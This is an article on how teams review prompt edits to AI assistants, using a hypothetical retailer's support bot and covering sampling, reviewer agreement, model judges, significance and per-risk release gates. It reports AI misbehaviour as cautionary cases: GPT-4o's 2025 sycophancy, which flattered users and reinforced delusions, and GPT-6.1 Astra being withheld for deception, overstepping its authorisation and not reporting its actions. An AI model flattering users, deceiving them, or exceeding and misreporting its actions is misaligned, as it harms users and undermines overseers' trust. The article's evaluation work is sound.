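A review that finds no failures still leaves some doubt. If 3% of outputs were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faults about 5% of the time. So after a clean sample of 100, the true rate could still be close to 3%, or 150 faulty conversations a day at the retailer. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs read gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. In one of Commey's tests, a model passed all 30 cases, and Commey's slightly different formula gave an upper limit of about 11%.

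These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault and the conversations are a random sample. If the reviewer misses one fault in five, the number of conversations needed to detect a 1% fault rises from 299 to 373. Running the same 30 questions ten times gives 300 outputs but won't reveal a fault that appears only when a customer asks something else.

### Choosing which conversations to read

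Targeted sampling makes rare faults much easier to find. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 5,000 daily conversations concern faulty goods bought more than 30 days ago, and the new store-credit rule causes misleading replies in ten of them. The fault affects 0.2% of all conversations, so a random sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of containing an example. But it affects 20% of the conversations on that topic, so a random sample of just 14 from that group has a 95% chance.

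The retailer can also sample by risk, for example by reading every conversation in which a customer mentions an injury. Software can also flag suspicious conversations, such as those where an answer about returns gives no deadline or the customer asks the same question twice. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar on hamel.dev, suggests starting with a random sample and adding more targeted methods later. If the random sample shows few problems, reviewers can write questions meant to make the assistant break its rules. They should still read some conversations at random, because flags catch only the kinds of fault that somebody expected.

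The failure rate in a targeted sample is not an estimate of the overall rate. Suppose reviewers read 50 conversations about older faulty goods and find ten failures, then read 50 others and find one. Eleven failures in 100 looks like a rate of 11%. But the first group makes up only 1% of the retailer's conversations and the second makes up 99%, so each group's failure rate needs the matching weight:

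0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.2%

This calculation requires a random sample from each group and a count of all the conversations in it. The estimate is still imprecise, because nearly all of the 2.2% comes from one failure among 50 ordinary conversations, and the true rate in that group could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers can seem to agree more than they do when failures are rare. Suppose they read the same 100 answers, both pass 90, both fail 4, and disagree about 6. Their agreement is 94%, but of the 10 answers that at least one of them failed, they agree on only 4.

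Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. If two reviewers agree on 94 of the 100 answers and each fails seven, they would agree about 87% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

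Disagreement between reviewers often means that the rule is unclear. Anthropic advises writing test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the retailer's reviewers disagree about whether an answer must mention the returns deadline, the returns manager should decide, and the reviewers should apply that decision to every answer. Comparing two answers can also be easier than rating each on a scale, and Commey notes that it often produces more agreement.

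Husain and Shankar prefer to give one expert the final say on quality. This is quick and keeps the labels consistent, but it can't show whether another expert would see a problem. For edits that need senior approval, the retailer could have a second person label a fifth of the pairs without seeing the first person's labels.

Reviewers also change their standards as they read. Shankar and colleagues described this in 2024, and the hamel.dev guide calls it "criteria drift". In the guide's example, a support assistant correctly follows a policy of passing refund requests to staff. The reviewer realises how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations. The guide therefore advises against writing a detailed scoring sheet before looking at any examples.

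Drift in a reviewer's standards can bias a comparison if the reviewer reads all the old answers first and then judges the new ones more strictly. Reading old and new answers in pairs largely prevents this, because the reviewer judges both at the same time. Once the criteria stop changing, the reviewer should relabel the early pairs.

Tired reviewers may miss faults without noticing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, many programmers admitted to reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, although reading conversations may tire people differently from reading code. The retailer can measure the problem by hiding answers with known faults among the real ones, ten in the first hour of a session and ten in the third. If a reviewer catches nine in the first hour but only six in the third, the sessions are too long.

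### Using a model as the judge

A language model can mark far more answers than a person can. Commey puts the cost at roughly $10 to $50 per 1,000 answers, compared with $1,000 or more for people. A model's marks match people's most closely when the question is narrow. Yang and colleagues checked their model judges against human labels, one requirement at a time, and found 95.6% agreement on average.

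That figure can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 5,000 daily conversations contain a certain fault. A judge that passed every conversation would agree with people 99% of the time but find none of the faults. A judge that is right 95.6% of the time on both good and bad answers would flag about 48 of the 50 bad answers, but also about 218 good ones, so only 18% of its flags would be correct. It would still be useful, because a person could find nearly all the failures by reading 266 conversations instead of 5,000.

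The retailer should therefore measure how many real failures the judge catches and how many good answers it wrongly flags. For this, Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend 100 to 200 human-labelled answers for each type of failure. Their longer guide advises setting aside 40% to 45% of these for a final test, including 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible.

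A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label job tasks as exposed to automation or not, then reworded the model's instructions three ways and tried each version on 1,000 tasks. The new labels matched the originals 84% to 89% of the time. The retailer should keep the judge's prompt fixed throughout a comparison and recheck the judge's verdicts against human labels after any edit.

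This variation can also show which outputs need human review. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when human readers disagree about a text, a model's label for it often changes with the prompt, though this differs between models. The retailer could give its judge two versions of the instructions and have a person review any answer that gets different verdicts.

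People should still do the first round of reading. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model might file these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would miss a recurring problem with slow responses. Husain and Shankar suggest that a person label at least 30 conversations before seeing a model's suggestions, because the suggestions could influence that person's judgement.

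### Privacy when reading real conversations

Customers type names, addresses and sometimes medical details into a support chat. UK and EU data protection law requires a company to use no more personal data than its purpose needs. Searching for rare faults by reading conversations at random conflicts with this requirement, because seeing three cases of a 0.1% fault could mean opening about 3,000 customers' conversations. Targeted samples expose less customer data and take less work to review.

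Before release, the retailer can use invented questions or rewritten versions of real ones. When reviewers need real conversations, software should first remove identifying details but keep the facts that decide whether an answer is right. If it deletes every date, reviewers can't tell whether a kettle failed on day 20 or day 40. Moving all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them.

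Such software will miss some details, so the retailer should also limit who can open the sample, log each access and delete the copies after a set time. If another company runs the model judge, the retailer must check that its contract and privacy notice allow it to send conversations to that company. A few trained staff can read the conversations that mention health. The retailer shouldn't leave all of these out, because they include the injury reports that most need a person's attention.

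## Reviewing aggregate metrics

A reviewer who reads 300 of the invented retailer's conversations covers 6% of one day's traffic. Totals and averages can cover all 5,000 conversations, often without anyone opening a customer's messages, and can reveal a small decline that no reader would notice. But the reviewer wants to know whether customers got the help they needed, and every metric measures a substitute that is easier to count.

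### What each metric measures

The score on an evaluation suite is usually the first number a reviewer gets. The grading behind that score can be done by code, a model judge or people, and Anthropic says that teams testing agents typically combine all three.

Anthropic also distinguishes suites of hard tasks, where a low score is normal at first, from regression suites. A regression suite contains tasks the system already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. Regression suites are more useful for judging a prompt edit because almost any new failure needs an explanation.

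The way a team adds up its checks also affects the score. A case in Commey's experiment could have several checks, such as whether the answer cited a source and whether it contained the expected fact. With generic rules added to the prompt, Qwen 2.5 passed 51% of the individual checks on the document task but passed every check in only 30% of cases. A customer needs the whole answer to be right, so the retailer should use the lower figure.

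Once a prompt is live, the retailer can also use these metrics.

| Metric | What it stands in for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average customer rating | Satisfaction | Few customers leave one, and a friendly wrong answer can score well |
| Complaint rate | Failures that customers notice | Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain |
| Share of conversations passed to staff | Questions the assistant can't handle | It falls if the assistant stops offering to pass people on |
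| Share of customers who use the assistant again | Usefulness | Some come back because the first answer failed |
| Share of answers read to the end | Interest | Short answers are easier to finish |

Usage figures are the hardest to interpret. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on a shopping assistant that works with images, used four in its A/B tests: how many people clicked or asked a follow-up question, how many scrolled to the end, how long they stayed and how many came back. The retailer's 60-word limit would probably increase the share of people who reach the end and reduce the time people spend, even if the answers no longer mentioned the returns deadline.

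*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chatbots that play characters, measures the share of people who use the product and, separately, how much those people use it. If an edit drives away occasional users, average use among the rest can rise. The project also tracks how often the model wrongly refuses a normal request, which would be more useful to a support team than the usage figures.

An A/B test makes the comparison fairer, because a sale or a postal strike affects both versions equally. But it doesn't make the metric a better measure of quality. In April 2025, OpenAI saw good A/B results for an update that made its model flatter users, then withdrew the update soon after. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which updates pass thorough tests but show no gain in live A/B experiments, often because companies can't afford to keep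 a comparison group on an old model for long. An old prompt is only text, so the retailer could keep a tenth of its customers on it for a month at little cost.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Metrics are even harder to read when several things change at once. The length limit Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt was one of three changes within seven weeks that made the product worse, and the other two didn't involve the prompt.

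| Change | When it was live | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

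Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. After complaints, it made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. A team that looked only at usage could have taken this as approval, but users told Anthropic that they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose less effort for simple tasks.

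The second change was meant to speed up sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. The software should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete it on every later turn. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

The length limit had passed weeks of internal tests. It was released with Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model that day got both changes. People who stayed on an older model would have given a cleaner comparison.

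Anthropic withdrew the limit because one evaluation showed a 3% drop on two models when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time. It didn't publish the number of tasks in that evaluation, or how many other evaluations showed no change. Those numbers matter because a team that runs many evaluations will get false alarms. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless edit, at least one will do so 64% of the time. A drop on two models is less likely to be chance, though both results came from the same evaluation. Removing a line about style also carries little risk, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence.

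InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The retailer could measure something similar in its own logs by counting how often the assistant looks up an order before answering a question about it.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the limit. The phrases the user quoted differ from the withdrawn line, so they may have been separate instructions.

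Anthropic also promised to keep testing the effect of each line of Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public version of the product. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and promised to evaluate every change to the system prompt, but did not explicitly promise that a person would approve each one. In July 2026 Willison noted that the team still reviewed critical changes manually and relied increasingly on automated code review for the product's "outer layers". A one-line limit on response length could fall into either group.

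### Removing lines one at a time

A team can test each line of a 40-line prompt by making 40 versions, each with a different line missing. It runs them all on the same cases and compares their scores with the full prompt's. A line may be harmful if the score rises without it, and unnecessary if the score doesn't change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the comparison works only if everything else, including the model, test cases and scoring, stays the same. Even then, deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may have its own effect. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on the software that runs AI agents, controls for this by replacing the instructions with meaningless symbols that take up exactly the same number of tokens. In another control, the model gets instructions meant for a different kind of task. If these help as much as the right instructions, the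 improvement probably doesn't come from what the instructions say.

Removing one line at a time can also mislead reviewers when lines overlap. Suppose the retailer's prompt gives the returns deadline in two places. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would leave the assistant without the deadline.

A team has to test combinations to find such effects. *HarnessMinusMinus* tested two paragraphs of instructions by including both, each one alone, and neither, with 2,133 tasks in each condition. Here are invented results from a similar test at the retailer, showing the share of answers about returns that contain everything the customer needs.

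| | No length limit | 60-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without "Always explain how to return a faulty item" | 80% | 78% |
| With that line | 92% | 76% |

The limit causes a drop of 2 points without the line about faulty items and 16 points with it. If the retailer tested the limit first and added that line a month later, the original test would no longer apply to the prompt customers were getting. Anthropic said its length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so something similar may have happened there.

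Forty lines form 780 pairs, too many for most teams to test. The retailer could limit its tests to pairs in which the edited line and another line affect the same kind of answer.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Anthropic reported "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after cutting most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. This result is more reassuring if those evaluations could detect small losses.

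Statisticians usually plan a test around two kinds of error. At the 5% level, a test of two equally good prompts wrongly reports a difference one time in 20. With 80% power, a test misses a real difference of a stated size one time in five.

Suppose the old prompt succeeds in 70% of cases and the new one in 67%. If the team tests them on separate sets of cases, each version needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800

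The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much individual results vary. The fall is squared in the denominator, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

It is much cheaper to run both prompts on the same cases, because the team can ignore every case that both pass or both fail. Only the results that flip matter. Suppose 10% of results flip, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. A standard formula, set out by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then gives:

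n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860

In 860 cases the team would expect about 56 new failures and 30 new passes, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce.

| Fall in the pass rate | Cases for each version, if the sets differ | Cases if both versions share them and 10% of results flip |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 310 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,800 | 860 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 | 7,800 |

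The suites of 50 to 200 cases that Commey recommends can therefore catch only large regressions. With 200 shared cases, of which 10% flip, the retailer could detect a fall of about 6 points or more with 80% power. With 50 cases, only five would flip, and the result would not be significant at the 5% level even if all five were new failures. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that such a test needs at least six flips to reach significance, even if all go in the same direction. It calculates that a 60-task comparison would detect a true improvement on 5% of tasks only 7.9% of the time, and that 157 tasks would raise this to 80%.

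Random variation between runs adds flips that the edit didn't cause. If 20% of results flipped instead of 10%, detecting the 3-point fall would take about 1,740 shared cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The paper recommends several runs per task.

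The computers that run the tests can also change the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model scored 6 points higher on the same coding tasks with unlimited computing resources than with the tightest limits. The company advises being sceptical of differences below 3 points on public leaderboards unless the test conditions match. The retailer's assistant doesn't run programs as a coding agent does, so hardware should matter less, but testing both prompts on the same machines at the same time is still sensible.

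Teams can also miscalculate how many cases they need. One comparison needed 1,028 shared cases, but Kotawala found that a tempting shortcut gave only 515 when used with three of five common formulas and tools. Similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. For example, 30 refund questions that differ only in the product's name provide little more evidence than one question asked 30 times.

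A reviewer shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof that an edit is harmless. If ten of 200 shared cases get worse and ten get better, the net change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a gain of about 4. A 4-point fall would mean 200 more failed conversations a day at the retailer.

The retailer could instead decide in advance on the largest fall it would accept, say 2 points, and release the edit only if the whole interval excludes a fall that large. If 10% of results flip, a new prompt that is as good as the old one needs about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing this test. People can't mark that many cases for every edit, so software or a model judge would have to mark them.

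Live A/B tests need larger samples because complaints are rare. Suppose the retailer wants to detect a rise in the complaint rate from 2% to 2.5%, which would mean 25 extra complaints a day if every customer had the new prompt. With an even split, it needs about 13,800 conversations with each version, which takes six days. If only 5% of customers get the new prompt, the test takes about 32 days.

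### How an average hides harm

A reviewer who looks only at the total can miss a serious problem, even in a very large test. Suppose 2% of the retailer's conversations are about product safety, and an edit makes those answers worse and all the others slightly better.

| Topic | Conversations a day | Success before | Success after | Failures a day before | Failures a day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
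| Product safety | 100 | 95% | 70% | 5 | 30 |
| Everything else | 4,900 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 495 | 397 |
| Total | 5,000 | 90.0% | 91.5% | 500 | 427 |

The total improves by 1.5 points, although six times as many customers get a bad answer about safety. Even if every safety answer failed, the total would still rise slightly, to 90.1%. A test set of 200 randomly chosen conversations would include only about four on safety, so the retailer should add more. With 40 safety conversations, it would usually detect the sixfold increase in bad answers.

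Commey's results for Qwen 2.5 contain a real example. These are the numbers of cases passed.

| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data (30 cases) | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents (30) | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions (30) | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total (90) | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The generic rules barely changed the total score but made answers from documents much worse. The full new prompt clearly improved the total, but it failed at least ten of the 26 document cases that the original prompt had passed. Extraction scores rose so much partly because the original prompt often failed to produce data in the strict format required.

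Commey ran each case only once and wrote both the prompts and the tests. The generic rules had the opposite effect on the other model, Llama 3, where passes on the document task rose from 19 to 22. A team therefore needs to test an edit on every model that will use it.

A live success rate can also rise because customers ask different questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that people adjust what they ask according to the answers they have received. Suppose the retailer's assistant succeeds on 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones, under both the old and the new prompt. If 20% of questions are difficult, the overall success rate is 88%. If the new prompt's curt answers discourage customers from asking difficult questions, and the share of difficult questions drops to 10%, the overall rate rises to 91.5% even though the assistant does no better on either type.

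*When Both Sides Adapt* recommends estimating performance separately for each important type of question. This doesn't work for questions that customers have stopped asking, because a live test has almost no data on them. The retailer can keep those questions in its evaluation suite, where their share stays fixed.

### Separate gates for each kind of risk

A gate based on the total would have approved the edit that damaged the safety answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each category of risk. A company first writes down what the system must do, then groups its test cases by risk and compares each group's results with that group's threshold. In their coding assistant example, at least 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured data must have the right format, and no code may contain a security violation. If any group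 misses its threshold, someone has to review the change before release.

Zhou suggests six categories for regulated software: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The hypothetical retailer could use simpler categories.

| Category | Cases | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | 60 | No failures |
| Customers' personal data | 60 | No disclosures |
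| Refunds and legal rights | 200 | The returns manager reads every new failure |
| Orders and deliveries | 300 | Pass rate no more than 3 points below the old prompt's |
| Tone | 100 | No gate, but the reviewer sees the score |

Even a prompt that passes all 60 safety cases could have a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The gate for orders and deliveries will sometimes block a harmless edit. If 10% of results flip, an equally good prompt will miss the threshold about one time in 20.

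False alarms add up across gates, as they do across evaluations. Five independent gates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would block a harmless edit 23% of the time, or nearly two of the retailer's eight edits a week. Staff would be tempted to rerun the tests until the edit passed, which would make the gates useless. The retailer could allow one rerun on fresh cases and require a person to read the failures from both runs.

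The evidence for this approach is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each one by hand three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items. These failures are a plausible example of a problem confined to one category.

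But the researchers reported neither pass rates by category nor an overall score, so readers can't check how much an overall score would have hidden. They chose their thresholds by intuition and used Claude's web interface, which didn't show exact model versions. They also tested model changes rather than prompt edits. This trial supports separate gates less than the fact that an average can hide a decline in one category.

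### Choosing which tests to rerun

Large suites can be slow and expensive, especially for agents that take many steps on each task. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, describe software that chooses which tests to run first after a change. They tried it on an agent that fixes faults in programs, using a suite of 500 cases:

1. The software takes the old version's results and logs for the whole suite and sorts the cases into groups of 5 to 19. Within a group, the old version worked in a similar way and mostly passed or mostly failed.
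2. After a change, it runs one to four cases from each group on the new version.
3. It compares the failures and logs with the old ones. For example, it checks what share of its steps the agent spent testing its work.
4. It ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse, so that the team can run the rest of the most suspicious groups first.

With 52 groups, the first look takes between 52 and 208 runs instead of 500.

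The study included two real prompt edits by the agent's developers. One changed the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of faults the agent fixed fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of 52 groups got worse. The other let the agent call tools directly instead of writing commands in a fixed text format. The agent's success rate rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse.

CASPER put the groups that had got worse nearer the top of the list than a random order did. On a measure of how early they appeared, it beat random order by 34% to 49% for the first edit and by 27% to 44% for the second.

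Some of those groups may have got worse only by chance. The researchers counted any increase in failures as a regression, so one extra failure in a group of five was enough. They also formed the groups from the old version's results. If the old version passed every case in a group, random variation could only make that group look worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found noticeable variation between runs on the same 500 cases, even with the temperature at zero.

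The retailer's suite is small enough to run in full for every edit. If the retailer later adds long tests in which the assistant looks up orders and issues refunds, it could use a method like CASPER's to decide which of those to run first. It should still run every product-safety case each time, because a wrong prediction there could leave a dangerous answer untested.

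## Deciding when outputs and metrics disagree

A team that reads outputs and tracks metrics will sometimes find that the two disagree. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, shortly before it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Test scores were good and trial users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers thought it behaved oddly. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The update involved further training, not a prompt change, but a team reviewing a prompt edit has to weigh the same kinds of evidence.

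### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks a new version went through: fixed test sets, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff and a small A/B test. The April update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had held back sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

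*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the version of ChatGPT it released, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Engineers made many candidates and A/B tested a handful with the best scores. Users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found that it praised users extravagantly and went too far to keep them talking.

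The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. The difference matters because a named fault is easier to investigate than a vague unease. Either way, OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well.

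| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman says all free users have the earlier version and paid users should follow that day, as Fortune reports |
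| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The emergency prompt edit was quick, but it could only reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's outputs less than further training does. A prompt may also have contributed to the original fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects".

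OpenAI's rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH only with GG would not have shown that both were unacceptable, so OpenAI also needed a minimum standard.

### What OpenAI has reported since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

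OpenAI has since reported mostly new measurements. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. Soon after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it did not mention the opinion of anyone who had read the responses.

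In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that Transluce, an outside nonprofit lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. It was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models, but OpenAI did not consider that enough to make up for the faults.

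NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that researchers voiced. Internal tests supported those concerns, finding more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is good evidence that OpenAI now stops launches over a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of what it would do if testers objected to a model that did well on every test. OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a case.

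OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

### How the two kinds of review compare

| | Output review | Metric review |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harms | A random sample usually misses them, but a targeted one can find them | A total hides them unless they have their own test |
| Small average shifts | Readers can't see a fall from 90% to 89% | A large enough sample can detect it |
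| Unknown problems | A reader can notice something nobody expected | A score covers only what the team chose to measure |
| Cost | High for every response | High to set up, then low for each run |
| Speed | Hours or days | Minutes for an evaluation suite, days or weeks for an A/B test |
| Auditability | Poor unless readers save the response and their reason | Good if the team keeps the data and the scoring rules |
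| Openness to bias | Readers' tastes, fatigue and expectations | The choice of metric, and which users respond |

Human judgement isn't necessarily better than metrics at finding rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who read 300 random messages would have only a 3% chance of seeing one. The company therefore writes difficult test conversations as well as checking live traffic. The testers noticed HH's flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Reading a few responses works best for faults like this, which are common but that nobody is measuring.

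Careful reading can take a lot of time. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in 850 conversations without telling the evaluators which model they were using. The work took 490 people a total of 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation. Responses from a retailer's AI assistant take far less time to judge, but the retailer still couldn't run a comparison like this for every prompt edit.

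Expert readers also disagree with one another. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging responses to people in distress. A single reader's objection may therefore reflect that reader's own standards as much as a problem with the response.

### The case for going by the metrics

Testers are few and unlike the people who use the product. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's intended style thoroughly, while about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If trial users prefer a new version, a few employees need a good reason to overrule them.

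The GPT-4o case may also make testers look more reliable than they are, because people remember warnings that prove right. Suppose a company makes 100 updates, of which ten are bad. Its testers feel uneasy about eight of the bad ones, but also about 27 of the 90 good ones. Their unease is justified for only 8 of 35 updates, or 23%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

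Users may also value something that experts dislike. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes one user who says the model talked him out of suicide, and reports that doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions in other users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

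Users can prefer a response that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. People who used the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A larger A/B test of user preference would measure that preference more precisely but would not detect the harm.

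Ratings also reflect only the user's view. The other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the conversation, and when the invented retailer's assistant wrongly promises a refund, the customer is happy with the conversation even though the shop has to pay for the mistake.

A low rate of correct objections is tolerable if each objection causes only a short delay. In the invented case above, 27 good updates would each wait a day or two, and the company would have a chance to stop eight bad ones. The low rate is a much stronger argument against a permanent veto, because the company would lose all 27 good updates.

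### The case for letting readers block a release

Good scores do not rule out faults that no one thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its good scores in April 2025 did not reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

Similarly, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 showed much less sycophancy than before, but the company later wrote tests for other kinds of sensitive conversation. In these, the August 2025 version behaved as intended in only 50% of cases on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show how much room for improvement there was in areas the standard release tests had not covered.

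In a blog post on OpenAI's account of the incident, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. One response is that OpenAI could have caught the fault without giving testers a veto. Its *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy, employees were working on a test for it, and its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. On this view, OpenAI's main failure was that it hadn't finished a test for a risk it knew about.

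People who read outputs also miss problems. If OpenAI's account is right, even its experts failed to identify the danger, though they noticed a change in tone. A company that relied on readers and neglected its tests would miss other faults.

Both points are sound, but a team can't write a test for a problem until somebody notices it. Readers should therefore be able to delay a release long enough to find out whether they are right.

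### Three workable rules

Either a failed metric gate or a reader's objection can block a prompt change, even if the other review is favorable. A reader who objects should have to point to at least one saved response, to prevent vetoes based purely on taste. Letting readers block changes causes more false alarms, since their mistakes add to those of the gates.

*A reader's objection must become a test within a set time.* Two working days would suit the retailer. The process could work like this:

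1. The reader saves the responses and says what seems wrong, even if the description is vague.
2. A colleague who didn't write the edit turns the complaint into test cases with a pass or fail rule. The reader confirms that the rule captures the objection.
3. The team runs the old and new prompts on the same cases.
4. If the new prompt does worse, or misses the minimum standard, the edit stays blocked until its author fixes it. Otherwise the reader's block ends.
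5. If nobody can write a usable test in time, a named person decides. The edit never goes live just because the deadline has passed.

Cheng and colleagues showed how to turn a vague complaint about flattery into a number. They took 2,000 forum posts in which people described a conflict and other members judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then counted how often a model said the writer was not in the wrong. The average across 11 models was 51%. OpenAI could have run a small version of this test on HH and GG in a day or two.

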